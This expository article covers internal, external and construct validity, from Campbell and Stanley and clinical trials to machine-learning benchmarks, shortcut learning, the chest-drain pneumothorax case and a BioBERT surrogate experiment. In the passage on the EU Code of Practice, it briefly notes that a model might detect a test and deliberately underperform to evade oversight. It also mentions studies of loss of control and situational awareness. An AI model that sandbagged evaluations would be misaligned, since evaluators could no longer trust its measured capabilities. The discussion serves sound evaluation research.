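# Internal and External Validity in the Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models

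## Internal and external validity in experiments and clinical trials

Internal validity and external validity are two standards for judging a study's conclusions. A conclusion is internally valid if the claimed cause produced the result in the study. It is externally valid if it also holds for other people, places, materials and times. Psychologists developed the distinction for experiments in schools and other social settings, clinical researchers adopted it for trials of drugs and operations, and people who test machine-learning models now use it too.

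The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the terms "internal validity" and "external validity" in a 1957 article on experiments in social settings. As Cook and Shadish recount in *Social Experiments* (1994), Campbell was unhappy with both field and laboratory research. Field studies of the time gave poor grounds for claims about causes. Laboratory studies gave better grounds, but it was doubtful whether their results held elsewhere.

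The best-known statement of the distinction came six years later, in Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), a handbook chapter for researchers on teaching. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment (whatever the experimenter introduces, such as a textbook, film or drug) made a difference in this particular instance. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect can be generalised. Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, though other writers have disputed its priority. They also warned that the two often conflict, since a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other.

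### Rival explanations for a result

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, define a treatment's effect as the difference between what happened to people who received it and what would have happened to those same people, at the same time, without it. Their example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain unless the infant starts a special diet early. Nobody can observe the same infant both with and without the diet, so researchers must compare treated infants with other infants, or with themselves at another time. No such comparison is perfect, and its flaws allow other explanations for the result. One possible explanation is a confounder, a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Education and income go together, for instance, but perhaps only because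 intelligence or family background raises both.

Campbell and Stanley sorted the rival explanations into eight kinds. Most of them show up in the simplest design, in which a teacher tests a class, tries a new method, and tests the class again.

*History* means outside events between the two tests. In 1940 a researcher named Collier had students read Nazi propaganda and measured their attitudes before and after. France fell while they were reading, which seems a likelier reason for the change than the propaganda. *Maturation* is change that comes with time alone, as when pupils grow older, hungrier or more bored. *Testing* is the effect of the first test on the second. People new to intelligence tests gain as much as three to five IQ points on average when they take one again, even if they aren't told what they got wrong. *Instrumentation* is a change in the measuring device, which may be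 a person. For example, an essay marker's standards can drift between the first batch and the second, so Campbell and Stanley suggest shuffling the two batches and hiding which essays came from which batch.

*Statistical regression* can make a group chosen for its low scores appear to improve without any real change. Suppose a test has an average of 10, pupils sit it twice, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, though nobody's ability changes between them. Pupils who scored 7 the first time are expected to move halfway back to the average, to 10 + 0.5 × (7 − 10) = 8.5, an apparent gain of 1.5 points. This happens because a group picked for low scores contains many pupils who had bad luck on the day, and that luck does not carry over to the second test. The calculation also works in reverse. Pupils who scored 7 on the *second* test averaged 8.5 on the first, so the same data can also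 appear to show a decline. Any remedial programme that admits people because they did badly will therefore appear to work even if it has no effect.

The other three kinds arise when the researcher compares groups. *Selection* means that the groups differed from the start, as people who chose to watch a television programme may differ from people who did not. *Experimental mortality* is loss of participants. If a study measures the effect of college by comparing first-year students with final-year students, the older group lacks everyone who dropped out. The last is an *interaction of selection and maturation*, in which the groups would have changed at different speeds even without the treatment. Sanford and Hemphill studied a psychology course at the US Naval Academy and found that the class taking it rose from 43.26 to 51.42 on a measure of social confidence, while a comparison class a year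 apart rose only from 55.82 to 56.78. The course could explain the larger gain, but it could equally be that students gain most of their confidence at one stage of their training and that the first class was passing through it.

### What a control group and a lottery remove

The first remedy is a control group, which takes both tests at the same times but does not receive the treatment. If O1 and O2 are the treated group's average scores before and after, and O3 and O4 are the control group's, the estimated effect is (O2 − O1) − (O4 − O3). A news event, a year's growth or practice at the test should raise both groups' scores, and the subtraction removes that increase. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment.

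In random assignment, a lottery decides who gets the treatment. Because the result doesn't depend on anything about the people, the groups tend to be balanced on every characteristic, including those nobody thought to measure. The balance is never exact, but it improves as the groups grow, and statisticians can compute how far off it is likely to be. Random assignment therefore rules out selection as an explanation for a difference between the groups, along with the tendency of one sort of person to mature faster than another. It also rules out regression to the mean, provided that the lottery divides a single pool, because if both groups consist of low scorers, both drift upwards by the same amount.

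Random assignment does not prevent bias that arises after pupils are assigned. If all the treated pupils sit in one room and all the controls in another, a joke in one room or a fire across the street could explain a difference between the groups, so Campbell and Stanley recommend randomising the sessions too. Observers should not know which pupils had the treatment, because they may rate them differently. Dropout is the most awkward problem. If the experimenter excludes treated pupils who skipped their sessions, the treated group keeps only the conscientious and healthy ones, while the control group keeps everybody. Campbell and Stanley prefer to count all pupils who took both tests in the group they were assigned to, even those who never received the treatment. This makes the treatment look weaker than it is, but it preserves the comparison between randomly assigned groups. Clinical researchers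 follow much the same rule, which they call intention-to-treat analysis.

Matching is the other familiar way to make groups comparable. Researchers pair each treated person with an untreated person of the same age, school marks and family background. Campbell and Stanley had no objection to matching before random assignment. An experimenter can pair similar pupils and then toss a coin within each pair, which gives a more precise result than randomising alone. But they attacked matching as a substitute for random assignment, and thought educational researchers had trusted it for thirty years without good reason.

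Their main example was a study by the sociologist F. Stuart Chapin on whether finishing high school made people more successful ten years later. The graduates had done better, but they had also earned higher marks in grammar school, lived in better neighbourhoods and had parents in better jobs. Chapin therefore matched graduates with non-graduates on six such factors. He began with 2,127 students, completed 1,194 interviews, and ended with 46 matched people, 23 in each group. Each added factor shrank the gap between the groups, but some of it remained, and Chapin cautiously attributed the remainder to schooling.

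Campbell and Stanley saw two faults in Chapin's matching. The first is again regression. To find pairs with equal marks, Chapin had to take graduates whose marks were low for graduates and non-graduates whose marks were high for non-graduates. Marks are partly luck, so on later measures each member of a pair tends to move back towards the average of their own group, which creates a gap that schooling did not cause. The second fault is worse because no statistical method can correct it. People leave school for many reasons beyond the six that Chapin recorded, and most of those reasons probably affect later success as well. Campbell and Stanley guessed that a better analysis would have eliminated Chapin's result, though they did not run one.

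Rothwell (2005), in *External validity of randomised controlled trials*, used the European Carotid Surgery Trial to show how a non-randomised comparison can mislead. The trial tested endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck and so prevent strokes. Of the 1,807 patients randomly assigned to surgery, 62 never had it because a surgeon or anaesthetist judged them too frail. When Rothwell compared them with the patients who did have the operation, surgery appeared to cut the odds of stroke or death within five years by more than half (an odds ratio of 0.46, where 1 means no difference). The randomised comparison, across all degrees of narrowing, gave 1.02, which indicates no overall benefit. Adjusting for the patients' recorded characteristics should have corrected the bias but increased it, moving the ratio from 0.46 to 0.32. Rothwell admits that the example is contrived,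 since everyone knew why those 62 had missed surgery. But their records looked much like those of the other patients, so a researcher working from the records alone would have had no warning of the bias.

### Threats to external validity

An experimenter can do all of this correctly and still learn only about the people in the experiment. Campbell later explained that this was part of the reason for the term "external validity". According to the chapter *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* in the book by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, students in the 1950s had concluded from the statistician R. A. Fisher's work on randomised experiments that randomisation dealt with every threat to validity, and Campbell wanted a name for the threats it did not address.

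Random *assignment*, which divides the people a researcher already has into groups, is easily confused with random *sampling*, which picks those people from a larger population. A psychologist who randomly assigns volunteers to groups can make a sound comparison, but only among unrepresentative people. Even a psychologist who draws 100 names at random from a lecture class of 250 can generalise with statistical confidence only to that class.

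Threats to internal and external validity also work differently. A threat to internal validity affects the scores directly, and the researcher mistakes this for an effect of the treatment. A threat to external validity changes how strongly the treatment works. In Campbell and Stanley's example, nine school systems turn a researcher away before a tenth agrees to take part. The tenth probably has higher morale and more zeal for improvement than the others. If that only raises all its pupils' scores, the comparison is still valid, because treated and untreated pupils benefit equally. If the new method works better in zealous schools than in ordinary ones, the result is correct for the schools studied but does not generalize to ordinary schools. This is the *interaction of selection with the treatment*, one of four threats to external validity that Campbell and Stanley list.

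Another threat to external validity is an *interaction of testing with the treatment*. Campbell and Stanley imagine an audience that fills in a 100-item questionnaire on anti-Semitism and then watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against prejudice with a love story in it. The questionnaire might alert viewers to a message they would otherwise have missed while following the romance, so the film might persuade only people who have just taken the test. Although the worry is reasonable, most of the studies they found showed no such effect, and a few suggested that a prior test weakened the treatment's effect.

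*Reactive arrangements* are effects of people knowing that someone is studying them. They try to work out what the experimenter wants, misbehave, or behave unusually well, none of which happens in an ordinary classroom. The best remedy is to make the experiment look like part of the normal routine. Campbell and Stanley admired a 1958 study by Page, in which 74 teachers rolled a marked die to decide which pupils would get written comments on a returned test. Page used the next regular test to measure the effect. As far as anyone could tell, none of the 2,139 pupils noticed the experiment. The comments improved later scores across twelve school systems and many subjects.

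The fourth threat, *multiple-treatment interference*, arises when the same people receive several treatments. In the 1890s the researcher Jost had a single subject, Professor G. E. Müller, memorise 40 lists of nonsense syllables in concentrated sessions and 40 in spaced ones. Müller did better with the spaced sessions. Research from the 1950s, which Campbell and Stanley cite, found this advantage only in people who learned many lists, as Müller did, and not in people new to such material.

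No experimental design secures external validity in the way that random assignment removes selection bias. Campbell and Stanley point out that, strictly, an experiment shows an effect only for people of that age and region at that moment in history, under that barometric pressure and that alignment of the stars. Researchers ignore the stars because experience outside the experiment has already given them beliefs about which conditions matter. A researcher studying iron bars can ignore the effects of an earlier weighing but should record the magnetic field, while a researcher studying teaching can ignore the magnetic field but should account for the effects of an earlier test. Generalising therefore rests on guesses about laws, which further experiments under different conditions can check one by one.

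### Four kinds of validity

In 1979 Cook and Campbell divided the two kinds into four, and Shadish, Cook and Campbell kept the four in 2002 with somewhat wider definitions. Each answers a question that a researcher faces when reading a result:

- Statistical conclusion validity: do the supposed cause and effect go together at all, and how strongly?
- Internal validity: is the link causal, or would the same outcome have appeared without the treatment?
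- Construct validity: which general ideas do the people, settings, treatments and measurements in the study stand for?
- External validity: does the causal link hold for other people, settings, treatments and measurements?

Construct validity is the new category, since Campbell had originally treated the naming of causes and effects as part of external validity. Suppose a course raises scores on a certain test. Internal validity concerns whether the course caused the increase, and construct validity concerns whether the scores should be called "reading comprehension". Cook and Shadish report that many scholars took internal validity to cover the theoretical name of the cause as well. In 1986 Campbell tried to stop this by renaming internal validity "local molar causal validity". *Local* confined the claim to the setting of the study, and *molar* meant that it concerned the treatment as a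 whole package, without identifying which ingredient caused the effect. The new name never caught on, although it is more exact.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell also insist that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs. *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* opens with Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to slight cues from people nearby about when to start and stop. The answers were right, but the inference that the horse could do arithmetic was wrong. By the same reasoning, calling a randomised experiment "internally valid" is imprecise, though Shadish, Cook and Campbell admit to doing so for convenience. Even with proper random assignment, the conclusion can be false if people drop out unevenly, the groups are too small to reveal an effect, or the analyst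 uses the wrong statistics. The same results can also support one inference well and another badly.

### A sound trial and ordinary patients

The Asymptomatic Carotid Atherosclerosis Study, published in 1995, is an example of that last point. It tested endarterectomy in people with a narrowed neck artery but no symptoms from it. Surgery lowered their five-year risk of stroke by about 5 percentage points. Rothwell's concern is how the surgeons were selected, not the comparison inside the trial. The organisers accepted only surgeons with good safety records, turned down 40% of applicants at first, and later barred surgeons whose patients fared badly during the trial.

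This matters because the operation can kill the patient or cause the strokes it is meant to prevent. Rothwell compared the trial's figures with those other surgeons published between 1990 and 2000.

| Outcome of the operation | In the trial | In published case series |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.14% (1 of 724 patients) | 1.11% (127 of 11,686, in 46 series) |
| Stroke or death | 1.50% (11 of 724) | 4.30% (92 of 2,122, in 8 series) |

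The second row uses only series in which a neurologist also examined the patients, as in the trial, because surgeons who assess their own patients report fewer strokes. The gap in that row is 2.8 percentage points, which would cancel more than half of the 5-point benefit if everything else stayed the same. A doctor who quoted the trial's figure to a patient at an ordinary hospital could easily have misled that patient, even though the figure was correct for the trial's own surgeons. Rothwell adds that the surgeons whom the trial rejected probably kept operating. The size of the error is uncertain because the case series recorded the harm done by operations but had no control group, so they cannot show how many strokes surgery prevented outside the trial.

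In the European trial, whose patients had already had symptoms, the measured benefit of surgery differed between countries with short and long delays. In some countries patients entered the trial a few weeks after their last symptoms, in others after more than two months. Among patients with severe narrowing, surgery reduced the five-year risk of a stroke on the affected side (counting strokes and deaths from the operation) by 19.9 percentage points at the fast centres and by 7.6 at the slow ones, where the margin of error included zero. Patients were not randomly assigned to fast or slow centres, so something other than delay may have contributed to the difference. Still, two trials with identical protocols, one in each kind of health system, could have led to opposite advice.

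Checking whether one's own patients resemble those in a trial does not always help. Rothwell compares two trials in which stroke patients took warfarin, a drug against blood clots. Only the patients in the first trial had an irregular heartbeat, a difference no one would have expected to affect the drug's safety. After adjustment for the other recorded differences, bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in the patients without an irregular heartbeat. This estimate is very uncertain (the plausible range is 2.4 to 250), but even a rate 2.4 times as high would matter to a patient.

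Some of this selectivity is avoidable. Rothwell cites a review of 41 trials by the US National Institutes of Health that found an average exclusion rate of 73%, but also an Italian trial of clot-dissolving treatment that enrolled 90% of the patients who arrived within twelve hours of a definite heart attack and had no medical reason to avoid the treatment. In a shorter article, *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, Rothwell (2006) remarks that one can generally work out the requirements of internal validity from first principles, whereas judging external validity takes detailed knowledge of the disease and of how doctors ordinarily treat it. Campbell and Stanley had made much the same point, using iron bars as an example.

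### Terms from machine learning

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, the *training set*. To find out whether the model can handle unseen examples, developers keep some back as a *held-out test set* and score the finished model on them. In the simplest case, a random split of one collection produces both sets. A *benchmark* is a test with fixed items and scoring that many research groups share so that they can compare their models.

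*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it is later applied to, as when a model trained on newspaper articles is applied to text messages. A *spurious correlation* is a link, in a particular dataset, between the right answer and a feature that has no bearing on the task. Suppose the hostile reviews in a collection of film reviews happen to be short. A model could then take what researchers call a shortcut, sorting most of the reviews correctly by length without detecting anything about whether the reviewer liked the film.

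## How the two terms apply to a trained model

Researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) usually judge a model by its score on a held-out test set. When a model with a good score then does badly on other texts, they tend to blame distribution shift. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) argues that this explanation is too easy. Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether two texts come from the same distribution, so they can attribute almost any failure to a difference between them. But the good score may have been misleading from the start. The paper borrows the terms "internal validity" and "external validity" from clinical trials to distinguish a misleading score from a real change in the data.

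### The cause, the effect and the participants

In a drug trial, the cause is the drug, the effect is a change in health, and the participants are the patients. For a language model, Elangovan and colleagues propose that the cause is what the model has learned, the effect is its score, and the participants are the data and any annotators, the people who supply the right answers. A test result is then internally valid if the model scored well because it had learned the relevant aspects of the language. A model can also get the same score because of bugs in the code, test items that leaked into the training set, a badly chosen sample or spurious correlations.

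They illustrate this with an invented study of customer emails. Researchers collect 500 emails from organisation A and 500 from organisation B to build a program that classifies them as positive or negative. Organisation A gives better service, so its customers write happier emails, and those emails also happen to contain the signature "FROM-ORG-A". A deep-learning model, which picks out its own features from the text, classifies over 90% of the emails correctly. A simpler model, based on words such as "great" and "mediocre", gets 75%. The software works properly and the difference is statistically significant, so the researchers conclude that the deep-learning model is better at customer sentiment analysis, when it has actually relied on the signature.

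The researchers could still correctly say that the deep-learning model got more of these emails right. It would probably do so again on new emails from the same two organisations, where the signature would still be more common in emails from happy customers. But they would be wrong to conclude that the model is better at judging how customers feel. Suppose that 90% of organisation A's emails are positive and 90% of organisation B's are negative. A program that checks only for the signature would score 90%. On emails from a third company, half of them positive and none with the signature, it would call every email negative and score 50%. Even within organisation A, it would miss every complaint, because it would call every email positive.

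The researchers' precautions could not have detected this. A random split puts the signature in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut works equally well in both. A significance test shows only that the gap between 90% and 75% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Elangovan and colleagues contrast this with a model that has learned to treat words like "good" as signs of a positive review, and then meets reviews that use "heartwarming" instead. They count this as a failure of external validity, because the model learned something relevant but its training data didn't cover enough of the language. They admit that "good" is a heuristic, a plausible rule that fails with negation or sarcasm, but they distinguish it from a spurious correlation such as the signature. Which features count as spurious is a judgment that depends on the task. If a company only wanted to sort emails from organisations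 A and B, the signature would be a useful clue.

The analogy with a drug trial also has an important limit. An experimenter can randomly choose which patients receive a drug, but cannot randomly choose which models have learned a task, or even observe directly whether a model has learned it. Researchers have to infer this from the model's behaviour, for example by altering test items and checking whether the answers change. Elangovan and colleagues used a less direct method in an experiment on sentences about proteins, and found signs that a model had relied on surface patterns.

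Campbell limited internal validity to the claim that the treatment as a whole made a difference in that setting, so he might have classified the email study differently. If the treatment is the choice of model, that claim holds, because switching to the deep-learning model raised the score. The mistake was to describe what the score measured as "sentiment analysis", which is an error of construct validity. Elangovan and colleagues count part of construct validity as internal validity, much as many readers of Campbell did before them.

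### Three other uses of the words

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) draws the line between internal and external validity differently. It reviews 107 survey papers on faulty evaluations across machine learning. It defines a *task* as something people describe in words, such as classifying images, and a *learning problem* as one dataset together with one metric, the rule for computing the score. Internal validity covers whatever can go wrong within a single learning problem. External validity concerns whether progress on that problem carries over to other learning problems and to the task it represents.

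Most machine-learning papers claim that a new method beats the old ones, and that claim can be false even on the original dataset. In machine translation, for instance, changing the settings of BLEU, a common automatic metric, can move a score by as much as 1.8 points, while the two best systems on one dataset were only 0.14 points apart. In the recommender-system comparisons that Liao and colleagues cite, a well-tuned older method outperformed all the newer ones. The papers introducing the newer methods had compared them with badly tuned versions of it. These are failures of internal validity, and they have nothing to do with whether a model understands anything.

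Liao and colleagues judge external validity by whether results repeat across learning problems. ResNet, an image-recognition design, beat the earlier VGG on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and again on a smaller one, CIFAR-10. A method that wins on many datasets is more likely to win on the next one. Yet of 103 papers they sampled from four major conferences, more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer.

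Shortcuts are mostly failures of external validity in this scheme. If a shortcut works throughout a dataset, the score on that dataset is accurate, and problems arise only when someone applies the model elsewhere. But Liao and colleagues also list "label leakage", where the input accidentally contains the answer, as an internal failure. Their example is a program that uses data including the account number to predict whether a person has a bank account. The email signature could be either kind of failure, depending on how closely it correlates with the right answer.

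Clinical researchers who build prediction models use the similar terms internal and external *validation* for two procedures. Internal validation means testing a model on data from the same source as its training data. Researchers may hold back some patients, or use cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts and test each part with a model trained on the others. External validation means testing the model on patients from another hospital, country or period. Neither procedure guarantees the corresponding kind of validity. The email model would easily pass internal validation, scoring over 90%. A model that relies on a shortcut could also pass external validation if the shortcut happened to work at the second hospital too. And a model may fail there for reasons other than a shortcut, since hospitals also differ in their equipment and patients.

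The terms also appear in European regulation. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those obligations. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon. In a full risk assessment, these companies must ensure that their tests have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

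The glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines internally valid test results as those that are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. Results are externally valid if they can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

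The Code uses "internal validity" very broadly. Its suggested ways of showing it include keeping test data out of the training set, as well as using large samples and significance tests, which Cook and Campbell would have put under statistical conclusion validity. Another is "mitigating spurious correlation", which places shortcuts under internal validity, as Elangovan and colleagues do. The Code also suggests limiting the model's ability to evade oversight, because a model might detect a test and deliberately underperform. Campbell and Stanley had a similar worry about people who know they are in an experiment, but they listed it as a threat to external validity. To show external validity, a company may document the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from real use. The Code has no separate requirement for construct validity.

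These definitions are not themselves law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that the Code is voluntary, and that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies may withdraw at any time, but they would then have to show compliance in some other way.

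The Act itself is binding. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

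### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Construct validity matters more for language models than for most drugs, because benchmarks have names like "reasoning" and "bias", and people disagree about what those words mean. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) describe four levels of measurement in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. The top level is a background concept, such as bias in all its everyday senses. The second is a systematized concept, an explicit definition such as "choosing the stereotyped answer when the text does not settle the question". The third is the measuring instrument, such as a set of questions with a scoring rule, and the fourth is the individual measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Without an explicit definition, it is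 hard to tell whether the questions measure the intended concept.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework published by Salaudeen and colleagues in 2025 to rate 19 studies of dangerous capabilities and tendencies. It rates each study on construct validity (whether it measures the intended property), content validity (whether it covers the whole of that property) and external validity. Two studies reported evidence of situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself, but Uuk and colleagues concluded that neither had settled whether the models knew facts about themselves or were repeating memorised text.

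Bean and colleagues (2025) examined the problem on a larger scale by reviewing 445 benchmark articles. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Strictly speaking, this figure is about statistical conclusion validity, since a benchmark could measure the right thing and still lack error bars. But researchers need to know whether two models really differ before they can say which ability they differ in.

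*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Desai and colleagues adapted a method that Campbell and the psychologist Donald Fiske published in 1959, which checks that tests of the same thing agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different things agree less (discriminant validity). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the correlation between how the two benchmarks ranked the models, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

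Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and some pairs for bias and refusal were negatively correlated. Rankings from capability benchmarks agreed well, but a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark as closely as with another reasoning benchmark.

How a benchmark scores answers also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. Desai and colleagues fitted a regression to see whether two benchmarks agreed more if they shared a concept or a score format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. Similarly, a benchmark's rankings for gender bias were closer to its own rankings for racial bias than to another benchmark's rankings for gender bias.

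Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a widely used test for bias. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. To see which explanation fits better, they took BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ's accuracy score is more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

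These results have an alternative explanation, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Better models tend to do better at everything, so tests of reasoning and knowledge could rank models alike even if they measure different abilities, just as children's reading and arithmetic both improve with age. The analysis did not control for general ability. Weak agreement is also ambiguous, because "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviors, each of which should have its own test. So the study does not prove that most of these benchmarks are bad. But if BBQ's accuracy score mostly reflects general ability, a high score is poor evidence that a model is unbiased.

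### The classifier that detected chest drains

A well-known case from medical imaging fits all of these categories. It involves a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined the model, which was trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain.

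The radiologist then checked the test set for drains and found one in 80% of the images with a pneumothorax, so most of these patients had already received treatment. The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The lower AUC for cases without a drain is a serious weakness, because a pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if it isn't.

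The gap alone does not prove that the model relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that the images with drains also had more accurate labels, which could have raised the score. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a later study of pneumothorax classifiers, provides better evidence. The models it tested predicted a collapsed lung with more confidence whenever a drain was visible, even in images labelled as having no pneumothorax. Still, the reliance was only partial, since an AUC of 0.77 without drains is well above guessing, although Liao and colleagues write that such models "completely sidestepped the original purpose of the task".

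This is a failure of internal validity under Elangovan and colleagues' definition, since it is doubtful that the model scored 0.87 *because* it had learned to recognise collapsed lungs. The remedy is to break the link between drains and the diagnosis in the training data, or at least in the test data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used training sets in which 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain and 75% of those without one did not. Its test sets contained equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and diagnosis. A model that relied only on drains would classify 75% of images correctly on data like its training set, but 50% on the balanced test. One of the two datasets has no drain labels, so the researchers trained a second classifier to find the drains and discarded the images on which it was unsure.

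Liao and colleagues call the chest-drain case an external failure because they are asking whether good performance on this dataset will carry over to the clinic. The 0.87 may be a fair figure for a hospital's archive, which is full of patients under treatment, but a doctor in an emergency department needs to know how well the model does on people who have just arrived. Even a model that ignored drains, and so took no shortcut, might do worse on these patients if their collapsed lungs were harder to see, which supports calling the failure external. The natural fix is to test on X-rays taken before treatment, preferably from several hospitals.

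A researcher using a framework like that of Salaudeen and colleagues could call it a construct failure instead, because the name "pneumothorax detection" is in doubt. The labels in ChestX-ray14 came from radiologists' written reports, and nobody verified them image by image, as *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. Some positive labels belong to images taken after treatment. A high score may therefore mean that the model can predict what a report mentions, which is a different skill from finding a collapsed lung. Fixing this requires defining the target more precisely and relabelling the images. The 2026 paper repeats its main test on a dataset in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which subgroups matter and labelling those too.

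These three readings mostly concern different inferences, so they can all be right at once. In other circumstances, their verdicts would differ. If every hospital in the world X-rayed its patients after treatment and had the same proportion of drains, the model's score would carry over everywhere, and Liao and colleagues would find no failure of transfer. Elangovan and colleagues would still object that the model had learned the wrong thing, which would matter to a doctor diagnosing an untreated patient.

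The repairs also address different problems. A balanced test set from one hospital can expose a model's use of chest drains as a shortcut for identifying collapsed lungs, but it can't show how well the model will work with another hospital's equipment. Adding more hospitals doesn't remove the shortcut if they all use drains. Better labels alone wouldn't remove it either, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in a perfectly labelled training set could still have drains.

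## An experiment on whether a model had learned surface patterns

Elangovan and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on BioBERT, a version of Google's 2018 language model BERT specialised for biomedical text. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the results are dated. But researchers still use similar methods, and the experiment shows how hard it is to distinguish between a model that learned the wrong thing and one that was tested on data unlike its training data.

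The task concerned phosphorylation, in which one protein attaches a phosphate group to another, often switching it on or off. Biologists record these reactions in databases, mostly by reading papers, which is slow. BioBERT had to classify paper abstracts, each with two proteins marked, by whether they reported phosphorylation between the two.

The data came from *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction* (Elangovan, Li and colleagues, 2022), which took its labels from IntAct, a database that lists interacting proteins along with the paper that reported each interaction. For example, one abstract reports that the protein AKT1 phosphorylates NR3C1, and also mentions PTEN. The pair AKT1 and NR3C1 is a positive example, and pairing either of them with PTEN gives a negative one. Labelling this way avoids manual work, but some labels are wrong because an abstract may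 describe a reaction that IntAct omits.

The training set had 139 positive pairs and 1,116 negative ones, and the test set had 44 positive and 308 negative. BioBERT flagged 24 test pairs as phosphorylation and was correct on 15, so its *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are correct) was 62.5%. It missed the other 29 positive pairs.

Elangovan and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other datasets, using BioBERT for ChemProt and ordinary BERT for SNLI. ChemProt, also made from biomedical abstracts, covers five kinds of relation between proteins and chemicals. SNLI tests language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

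### Imitating BioBERT with a simpler model

Nobody can read BioBERT's rules from its millions of internal numbers, so Elangovan and colleagues tried to imitate it with a *surrogate*, a model simple enough for a person to inspect. They reduced each abstract to a few surface features, then fitted one surrogate to predict the true labels from those features and another to predict BioBERT's answers. If the features predict BioBERT's answers much better than they predict the true labels, BioBERT may be relying on those features.

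They tried two kinds of surrogate. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from individual common words and ignores their order. The other kind adds a decision tree, a flowchart of at most four questions in a row, which uses the Naive Bayes answer along with features about distances and counts. The paper explains these features with the sentence "GENE_A interacts with CHEMICAL_C and binds to CHEMICAL_C and CHEMICAL_D". For the pair GENE_A and CHEMICAL_C, they are:

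- The share of the words that each name takes up. The sentence has ten words, so CHEMICAL_C, which appears twice, gets 20%, and GENE_A gets 10%.
- The length of the shortest stretch of text that contains both names and a particular trigger word. This is four words for "interacts" and six for "binds".
- The length of the shortest stretch that contains both names and any trigger word, here four.
- The share of sentences that mention both names, here one out of one.

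Entities mentioned close together are often related, but not always. If an abstract contained the sentence "Protein A phosphorylates B but not C," a rule based on distance would probably classify A and C as related too.

To compare two sets of answers, Elangovan and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The correction matters because a program that answered "no" to every test pair would be right 87.5% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

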